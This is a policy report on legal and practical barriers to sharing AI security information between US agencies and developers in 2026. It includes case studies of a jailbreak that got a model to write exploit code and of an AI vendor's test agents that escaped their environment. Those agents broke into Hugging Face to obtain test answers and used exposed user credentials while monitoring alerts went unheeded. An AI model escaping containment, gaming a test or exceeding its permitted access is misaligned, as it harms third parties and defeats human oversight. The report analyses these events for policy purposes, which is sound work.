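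Privacy law prohibits some sharing. A federal statute on stored communications stops companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from freely disclosing the contents of their customers' messages, or giving customer records to the government. It has exceptions for consent, for court orders and other legal process, and for protecting the company's own rights or property. A company may also disclose information to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear how far the statute applies to conversations with an AI model.

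A developer that believes a user is about to release a pathogen can therefore call the FBI. It has a weaker legal basis for reporting a few dozen accounts that ask mildly worrying questions over six months, which is probably the more common case and the one where an agency's files would help most. Test results contain no customer messages, so privacy law is no reason for a developer to withhold them.

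### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address these fears. The Act is voluntary and protects two kinds of information. The first is a "cyber threat indicator", which the U.S. Code defines as information necessary to describe or identify things such as hostile probing of a network, a way to defeat a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. The second is a defensive measure, such as a software fix or a signature that detects an attack.

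A company that shares either kind for a cybersecurity purpose gets several protections:

- People cannot successfully sue it for sharing or receiving the information, provided it followed the law's rules. When it shares with the government, it generally has to use channels run by the Department of Homeland Security to get this protection.
- Exchanging the information with a competitor does not break antitrust law.
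- The public cannot obtain the information through federal or state freedom-of-information requests, and the company does not lose legal privilege by sharing it.
- Regulators face limits on using the information against the company.

The company must first remove personal information that is unrelated to the threat. The law also protects companies that monitor their own networks, since this monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules. CRS lists defensive measures among the activities that companies can carry out without liability. Under the narrower reading in WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), a company may use these measures but is not protected from lawsuits if the measures cause damage.

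The Homeland Security condition matters for AI because developers often deal with other parts of the government. A developer that reports a flaw only to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, may not get the full protection from lawsuits. It could also send the same report through the Homeland Security channel, if someone on its staff knows to do so.

CRS notes that the law does not specifically address AI. The Department of Homeland Security's guidance, last updated in November 2025, does not mention AI either, according to CNAS. The answers below are therefore interpretations of the definitions, and a court might disagree with some of them.

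| What a developer might report | Does the law protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in widely used software | Yes, because a vulnerability is an indicator |
| How a runaway agent broke into another company | Very probably, because methods of defeating security controls count whoever or whatever uses them |
| A breakout that stayed on the developer's own test machines | Probably the method, but not the agent's apparent reasons or how the developer trained it |
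| A test showing that an unreleased model is very good at hacking | Probably not, unless the report describes particular flaws or methods |
| A rival's campaign to copy a model through distillation | Unclear |
| A user who seeks help with a biological weapon | No, unless the user also threatens a computer system |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is hard to fit under the cyber information-sharing law because a rival may only be asking the model questions, though far more of them than an ordinary customer would. The law's definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A developer could reply that its business contracts are not consumer terms, or that the rival used fake accounts, but it would have to argue this in court. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat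 intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law should be updated for matters such as distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The government may use an indicator it has already received to respond to a specific threat involving a weapon of mass destruction, but this permission does not widen what companies can send under the law's protection.

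The law therefore protects reports about particular attacks and flaws much better than reports about what a model can do. Officials need reports about capabilities more when deciding whether to restrict a model. Companies can still legally share reports that the law does not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the government test their models even though this law gave the results no special protection.

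### Where the law stands

Congress has let the government's cyber information-sharing law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. It revived the law with a short extension each time, and added a third in September 2026. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026, in an article carried by CNA, that the law would expire the following month. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), it was still in force on 23 November and was due to expire on 11 December.

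A long-term renewal of the information-sharing law has broad support but no clear route through the Senate. The House passed its annual defence bill in July with a section that would renew the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that this section would also add a definition of AI, and that 35 business associations want Congress to keep it. But the Senate voted 50 to 46 on opening debate on its own defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, also has a demand unrelated to AI. He will not support a long renewal unless it bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

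If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, but the law will not protect what they share from then on. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* says the added risk falls particularly on exchanges between private companies. Nobody seems to know how much difference this makes in practice. CNAS quoted a legislative staffer who predicted that an expiry would cut threat information sharing by perhaps 80 to 90%. Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call seven months later that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction, because the law was in force for most of that period and the longest gap lasted only six weeks.

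Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If he is right, AI companies may be among the worst affected, since many developers and neoclouds are new to these arrangements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported something similar on 20 November. Bureaucracy Times says the experts it consulted called uncertainty over liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

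Renewal alone would probably not fix this. Sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had fallen to an all-time low even before the law first expired, according to *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The reasons it lists include fear of liability, the narrow range of information the law covers, too many low-value reports, and how little useful information agencies sent back. A later expiry date would ease only the fear of liability.

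### Competition law

The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, offers to combine findings from AI developers that "cannot legally exchange findings" with one another. On the same page, it also makes a much weaker claim, that sharing directly would expose developers to antitrust action. The institute wants to be the intermediary, so it has a reason to describe the barrier as high.

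The main American antitrust statute forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may not fix prices or divide up customers, but when they only exchange information, courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that it should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. They said properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns because the information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

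The strong claim is therefore wrong, at least for security information. The 2015 law went further than the guidance and exempted exchanges of threat indicators between competitors, though it does not permit them to exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans. Developers already share security information. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress that the Forum maintains a mechanism for sharing among its members (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). The six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are direct competitors.

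The fear has some basis, though. The 2014 statement is about cyber threats and long predates today's AI models. It does not bind courts, and private companies can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them, which left lawyers with less to rely on. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for "clear guidance on antitrust and export controls", which suggests the companies still see a problem.

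A developer's antitrust risk depends on what it tells its rivals. Sharing a method that defeats every company's safeguards should carry little risk, because it is close to ordinary threat information. Sharing an unreleased model's test scores is riskier, since rivals can also use them to judge how strong an upcoming competing product will be. The size and date of the next training run are competitive plans, which the 2015 law expressly leaves unprotected. An agreement among developers to hold back their models would be riskier still, because antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from limiting what reaches the market.

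None of this stops a developer from giving the same facts to the government on its own, because reporting to an agency is not an agreement with a rival. An intermediary that removes names and waits a few months before passing findings on would also reduce the risk. But using an intermediary does not guarantee that the exchange is lawful, because rivals can also fix prices through a third party. Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department has approved cybersecurity sharing plans this way, including one for a commercial sharing platform in 2014.

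### Limits on intelligence about American companies

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, restricts what the agencies may collect about "United States persons". The term covers citizens and permanent residents, and also companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. The NSA therefore may not break into OpenAI's systems to find out how a training run is going, as it could with a Chinese developer.

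Agencies still have several lawful ways to collect information. They can read what a company publishes and collect information with its consent, so a developer can invite the NSA to examine its model. The FBI can investigate when it has grounds to suspect a crime or a foreign spy. The agencies can also watch foreigners who target American companies. Their best-known power to do so is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of non-citizens outside the country. It expired in June 2026, although surveillance under it can continue until March 2027, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

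When an American turns up in intercepted messages, intelligence agencies normally hide the name in their reports, and officials who need it have to ask. Officials who came across Jensen Huang this way did ask, so the rule only delayed them in learning his name. But another reader might not have realised that the unnamed American executive ran the world's most important chip company, and so might never have asked.

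American policy bars intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give domestic companies a commercial advantage. An agency could warn a developer that a foreign rival was stealing from it, but it should not give the developer that rival's training methods.

Congress and the president could relax the limits on American companies, but the case for doing so is weak while developers can consent to the same access. It would also be politically difficult. More than two dozen groups, including the ACLU, recently asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of bills that must pass this year. They say officials have misused Section 702 against protesters, journalists and members of Congress.

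### Incentives

Sharing can be legal, safe and still a bad deal for the company that does it. Suppose five cloud companies face the same method of attack, and the first victim could warn the others. Reporting costs it $1 million in staff time, legal advice and lost business. The warning saves each of the other four $500,000. The group would gain $2 million for a cost of $1 million, but the victim would bear the whole cost and receive nothing. In general, a report is worth making for the group as a whole when

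(n − 1) × b + r > c

where n is the number of companies, b is the benefit to each of the others, r is whatever the reporting company gains itself, and c is its cost. A company that looks only to its own interest reports when r > c. Reports that pass the first test and fail the second go unmade.

In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model (*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003), companies that share information spend less on their own security because they benefit from what the others have learned. They can still end up safer, or reach the same level of protection for less money. But each company would do better still by receiving reports and sending none. Without a reward for contributing or a penalty for holding back, companies break their agreement to share, and security suffers. Sharing can also lower security in the model when companies cut their spending by more than the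 information is worth.

The problem is probably worse among AI companies than in this model, because a developer that explains how it found a dangerous capability may also reveal how to build it. An agency that warns a cloud builder may lose a source it spent years recruiting, while the builder gets the benefit of a safer site. Officials can lose their careers for revealing too much, but they rarely have to answer for an attack that a warning would have prevented.

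The usual remedy for free riding is to give information only to those who contribute. Private groups can do this by expelling members who never report anything. But the 2015 law, whose text is on govinfo, gives the government no power to demand information from companies, or to deny warnings or contracts to those that don't share indicators. Congress had good reasons for these limits, which keep a voluntary programme from quietly becoming compulsory, but they also mean that free riders have little to lose by not sharing.

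Companies also fear being punished for candour. A developer that reports an incident may attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a rival that stays silent about the same problem looks safer. Reuters found, in the article carried by CNA, that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed breakouts by their AI agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear is a plausible reason for the delays, though investigations also take time and some developers may not have noticed what their agents did. Anthropic had given intelligence agencies early access to the restricted models, so the June 2026 order against it is unlikely to have encouraged other developers to be as open.

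The White House's task force appears to recognise the problem. At its November meeting, members discussed how companies in critical sectors could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law already limits how regulators can use shared indicators, but companies that share them can still lose customers or face questions from senators.

### Too few people who know two fields

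People can fail to share a fact they have no wish to hide because they don't recognise its importance. A chip engineer may know that a protection fails when someone has physical access to the machine, but not that a developer plans to rely on that protection abroad. An intelligence analyst may see a front company buying cooling controllers and not realise that it matters. Each would need to understand some of the work of the people who could use the information to know it was worth passing on.

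The Frontier Security Institute says the government lacks the technical depth to keep up with AI models, and the evidence for this is stronger than for its claim about antitrust. CAISI's small budget is one sign. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST had stopped adding context to many of the software flaws it records. He blamed a lack of staff and money. People do move between the fields. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former NSA cybersecurity chief helped with the SL5 standard. But when a company hires from an agency, the agency loses someone who can talk to the companies.

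### What a law could change

Liability and competition law are the barriers Congress could most easily address. It could renew the 2015 law for ten years and extend its definitions to cover dangerous capabilities, weapons misuse and runaway agents. The main problem with antitrust is uncertainty, so the antitrust agencies could help without waiting for Congress by updating their 2014 statement. Congress could also let companies report serious dangers to the government despite a confidentiality agreement. Even with these changes, chip makers and developers would still have good reasons to keep their designs from competitors.

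Legislation can overcome some of the reluctance to report by making reports compulsory. A 2022 law already requires reports of cyber incidents, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The White House has been reviewing that rule since 1 October 2026, and it is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident.

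This duty falls on the company that suffers the incident. After a break-in like the one in July 2026, it would clearly apply to Hugging Face, if the company were large enough, but less clearly to OpenAI, whose agents did it. A developer that found a dangerous capability in testing would not have to report it, because no incident had occurred. A broader law could close these gaps, but companies still could not report what they had not noticed, and a company that reports only because it must will probably write as little as it can.

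Classification depends mostly on presidential orders and the judgement of individual officials. Congress can pay for more clearances and require more unclassified summaries, but a useful warning could still reveal how the government obtained the information. The shortage of people who understand two fields would take longest to fix, because even if a single budget funded the posts, the people who fill them would need years of experience in both fields.

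## Three cases from 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and in September three agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. In each case, someone lacked a fact that someone else had. Sharing it earlier would have helped, but sometimes only a little, because people had also misread warnings they already had, and some disagreed about how much risk to accept.

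### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a single underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The Commerce Department issued its order three days later.

| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
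|---|---|---|
| By 12 June | Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon knew, and then officials. Anthropic has not said when it found out |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The order reached Anthropic | Officials knew their reasons, but their letter gave no details |
| Later on 12 June | Anthropic shut off both models and published a statement | The public learned of the order. The statement did not mention Amazon |
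| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic, Amazon and officials were reviewing the evidence together |
| 30 June | The government lifted the order | Anthropic published its account of Amazon's findings and its own tests |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide | |

Most of what the public knows about the officials' reasons comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of a report by the Amazon researchers. They had used a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers both raised concerns, and that the department also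 feared the models would be diverted to the wrong users. If the NSA was involved, officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw.

Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. By then officials had given the company only verbal evidence, so it may not have had all the facts, but anyone who read only the first statement would have thought the finding more trivial than it was.

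Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that result is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have kept this ability from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its post does not include the requests or the models' answers. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That judgment is more independent, but it too reached the public through Anthropic.

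The company also objected to the standard officials had applied. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nobody could release a new model.

A shared factual basis for the decision would have contained at least five things:

| Fact | Who had it, or could have found it, on 12 June | Why it mattered |
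|---|---|---|
| The exact requests and answers in Amazon's report | Amazon and officials. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the right one | Shows what the jailbreak allows |
| Whether weaker models can do the same | Anyone with the report and a few hours | Shows whether withdrawing Fable 5 reduces the danger |
| Results of safeguard tests before release | Anthropic, and the American and British government testers who took part | Shows whether the jailbreak is an exception or one of many |
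| Whether a hostile group was using the jailbreak | Intelligence agencies and Anthropic, which keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days | Shows how urgent the matter is |
| How many customers the order would cut off | Anthropic | Shows what the order costs |

The comparison with weaker models was probably the most useful missing fact, and it was quick to obtain. Anthropic had already claimed in its 12 June statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. If officials had called Anthropic before sending the letter, they might have heard this within a day. They would have had good reason to check the claim, and CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, could have repeated the test. It is not public whether anyone asked CAISI first.

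Officials may also not have realised how much the order would shut down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans, including those using Mythos 5 to defend networks. The government's decision to let US organisations back in first suggests that it had not meant to cut them off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now need nationality checks. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included people able to fix the problem.

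Even with all five facts, reasonable people could have disagreed, because the AI industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledged this when it proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak scores low on the first criterion and probably on the second. But it could score high on the other two, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to do and easy to think of. The published draft does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

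Anthropic made its main factual argument on the first day, but the government kept the order in place for 18 days, which also suggests that officials wanted more than facts. Before the government lifted the order, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's jailbreak in over 99% of cases, although it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

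Earlier sharing would therefore probably have led to a narrower order, or a request to fix the jailbreak while the model stayed on sale. The government might still have acted, because Anthropic thought a narrow jailbreak was an acceptable risk in a model with hundreds of millions of users, and some officials apparently did not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

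| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during training | One OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff investigated and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Incident responders found a serious internal compromise. Their leaders did not grasp that agents were working together |
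| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, probably on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public knew that an AI agent had done it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe | Each company had part of the evidence |
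| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI did not yet see a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both knew that the incidents were probably connected |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public knew |

Published accounts give different start dates because they count different events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which runs from 9 to 13 July and includes the agents' preparations on other parties' computers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood's web page lists the dates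 in scope as 26 June to 13 July. These accounts are all consistent with a break-in on 11–13 July. Hugging Face's first announcement is too, because it described an intruder moving through its systems over a weekend, and 11 July was a Saturday.

OpenAI's accounts of how it found out differ more. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the later technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI learned of the break-in only through this exchange. *Now we have a timeline of the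 OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs much the same sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

Most of what went wrong before 11 July happened inside OpenAI. The monitoring tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who handled the alerts did not understand how serious the behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An outside channel would have helped little at this stage, because OpenAI's staff had to recognise the problem before they could report it.

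One possible exception is an incident on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, when agents in an unrelated training task found six Hugging Face users' access credentials exposed on the internet and used some of them. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if its staff had understood the incident and told Hugging Face that AI agents were collecting its users' credentials, Hugging Face could have searched for other exposed credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 more in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff knew in May, because the company pieced together many of these events only after the attack.

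A clearer failure to share information occurred between 17 and 20 July. OpenAI knew that its agents had seriously compromised its internal systems earlier in the month. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it. Its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, but whether this happened by 17 July is not public. The companies were in contact on 17 July, but about OpenAI's data. If each had described its own incident, they might have connected the incidents three days sooner.

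This would have been too late for Hugging Face, whose attacker had already stopped, but it could have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's internal computing systems and gained access to credentials for several others. OpenAI started shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert that day, so two days' notice would probably have been enough to prevent both. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, but an agency could have connected the two incidents only if OpenAI had reported its own.

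The outside investigation supports only part of this chronology. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total to understand what the agents had done. They were not investigating which managers knew what in May. The dates of the internal alerts therefore depend on OpenAI's own account, which is fairly believable on this point because it makes the company look bad.

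According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. The blocked requests therefore probably caused little delay, but a smaller company without its own AI hardware might have been unable to do the analysis. Hugging Face might have avoided the problem if it had already been on a developer's list of trusted defenders. OpenAI added it to a programme for trusted defenders after the attack.

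### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
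| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

For the first several weeks, OpenAI had nothing to share because it did not know what had happened. After it found out in August, it was responsible for the delay, which lasted at least ten days, or about 40 if it found out at the start of the month. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the facts, because it was reviewing a lot of agent activity that summer and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. But it had contacted Hugging Face the day it found the credentials, before it was certain of a connection, and on 28 July it had said publicly that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

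If OpenAI had told Australian officials earlier, they could have examined the portal's records and closed any weakness the agents had used. Such records are often easier to interpret when they are recent, and some organisations delete them after a few months. The officials could also have considered the incident when deciding how much to rely on OpenAI's products. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, a week before it told them.

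METR and Redwood's investigation would not have uncovered the 18 June incident, because that date falls outside both versions of the period they covered. OpenAI had reason to limit a short investigation to the days around the Hugging Face attack. But when the company that had the accident chooses which period to examine, outside investigators can say little about whether similar accidents happened at other times.

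### The advisory on Chinese distillation

GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack, came from the Chinese company Z.AI. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Z.AI and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The others are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens taken from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

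| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The campaigns began, according to the agencies | Each American company could see only its own part |
| February 2026 | OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee on China | The committee had one developer's evidence |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies | The public knew some of the names. Anthropic shared intelligence with other developers and the authorities |
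| 23 April | A White House memo accused China of industrial-scale distillation | Officials were openly treating it as a national problem |
| 8 September | The agencies published their advisory | The public had six names and the models that each company had targeted |

The advisory was more detailed than the earlier accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory specified which models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests.

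The agencies claim that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their activity across model developers, cloud platforms and other infrastructure so that no single company would notice. Their announcement, quoted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, calls this avoiding "single-point detection". The White House had described tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

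A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose a company sends 10 million questions from 20,000 accounts, or 500 per account, about as many as a busy ordinary customer might send. If it divides them evenly among four American developers' models and five resellers, each developer receives 2.5 million and each reseller passes on 2 million, mixed in with other customers' questions. The developers can read the questions but may not know who sent them, while the resellers know who pays for the accounts but may have no reason to study the questions. Someone who could compare all nine companies' records might see that thousands of accounts were following the same plan.

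A reseller in the example does not have enough evidence to recognise the campaign, however careful its staff are, whereas OpenAI had enough to recognise its problem when it missed the warnings in June and early July. The campaign therefore goes undetected partly because information is not shared.

Some evidence suggests that sharing information helps. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that Anthropic identified the companies behind several campaigns from information attached to their requests, the infrastructure they used, and what industry partners had seen. It is unclear how much the partners added, and Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion alone, though with less confidence.

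The agencies' recommended immediate steps include sharing more information between model developers, cloud companies and the aggregators that give customers access to many models through one account. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) passed the advisory on two days later to American water utilities, which use WaterISAC to exchange warnings about threats. Its summary suggests that the sharing measures are mainly for model developers. If so, the advice is weakest for resellers and aggregators, which may hold the best evidence of who the customers are. They also earn money from every request, so they have less reason than developers to look for suspicious customers. When the agencies gave this advice, it was still unclear whether the 2015 law protects reports of distillation.

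Better detection would not necessarily have stopped the campaigns. The agencies still described them in the present tense in September, about seven months after OpenAI's memo to Congress. A developer can close the accounts it finds, but a company with tens of thousands of accounts can open more. Sharing information might make this slower and more expensive. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether that would be enough to protect the American lead, because the advisory measured how much data the companies took, not how much the data improved their models.

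Governments and companies also disagree about the conduct itself. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. The agencies accept this, but object to copying restricted abilities from another company's model to build a rival. According to TechRadar, the Chinese Embassy denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing values intellectual property protection. More data from American companies could help establish who opened the accounts and what they asked, but it could not settle how far a company may go in learning from a competitor's product.

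American policy towards the Chinese companies also depended on factors other than evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the White House memo appeared while Trump was preparing for his trip to Beijing, where he hoped for economic concessions. Officials knew about the distillation campaigns by the time of the trip, yet some Chinese companies still had clearance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

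## The channels that exist in late 2026

As of late 2026, the US government and the largest AI developers have several channels for exchanging information, most of them less than a year old. These channels work reasonably well for sharing test results and reports of software flaws, but they carry much less information about who is attacking AI companies or what has gone wrong inside those companies. Few of the channels are known to include neoclouds or specialist hardware security companies.

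| Channel | Who takes part | What passes | Secrecy | Duty to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI and at least five developers | Models go to CAISI, findings return to the developer | Mostly confidential | None |
| TRAINS taskforce | More than ten federal agencies | Expertise and test results within government | Little published | None for companies |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, CISA, Treasury and willing developers | Early access to models, some results in return | Classified benchmark | None |
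| Gold Eagle | Treasury, Pentagon, CISA and companies that the government has not named | Software flaws go in, fixes and priorities come out | Confidential while a flaw is open | None |
| Partnerships under the June 2026 memorandum | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence agencies and willing companies | Threat intelligence, joint tests, help with vetting | Unknown | None for companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Confidential among members | None |
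| California's reporting law | Developers and a state office | Reports of serious incidents | Exempt from public records requests | Required |
| October 2026 guidance | CISA, NSA and CAISI write, developers read | Advice | Public | None |

### Government tests before release

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the body now known as CAISI test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave only two companies a point for sharing with government. Google and Microsoft would probably now earn that point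 too.

In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reports that the centre, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers can presumably still learn how their own models did, but people who relied on the published reports, such as a cloud builder deciding how well to guard a site, no longer get new ones.

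Within the government, CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members design tests and assess risks together, so a nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous when CAISI's staff could not.

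TRAINS has no company members, so anything it learns can reach a developer only through CAISI or another agency. The CIA and the FBI were not founding members, though they are among the agencies most likely to know who is trying to steal a model. Membership had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, so they may have joined since. The taskforce does not appear to have published any of its joint assessments.

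Executive Order 14409 added a second route in June 2026, this time centred on the NSA. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process has four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
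3. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together.

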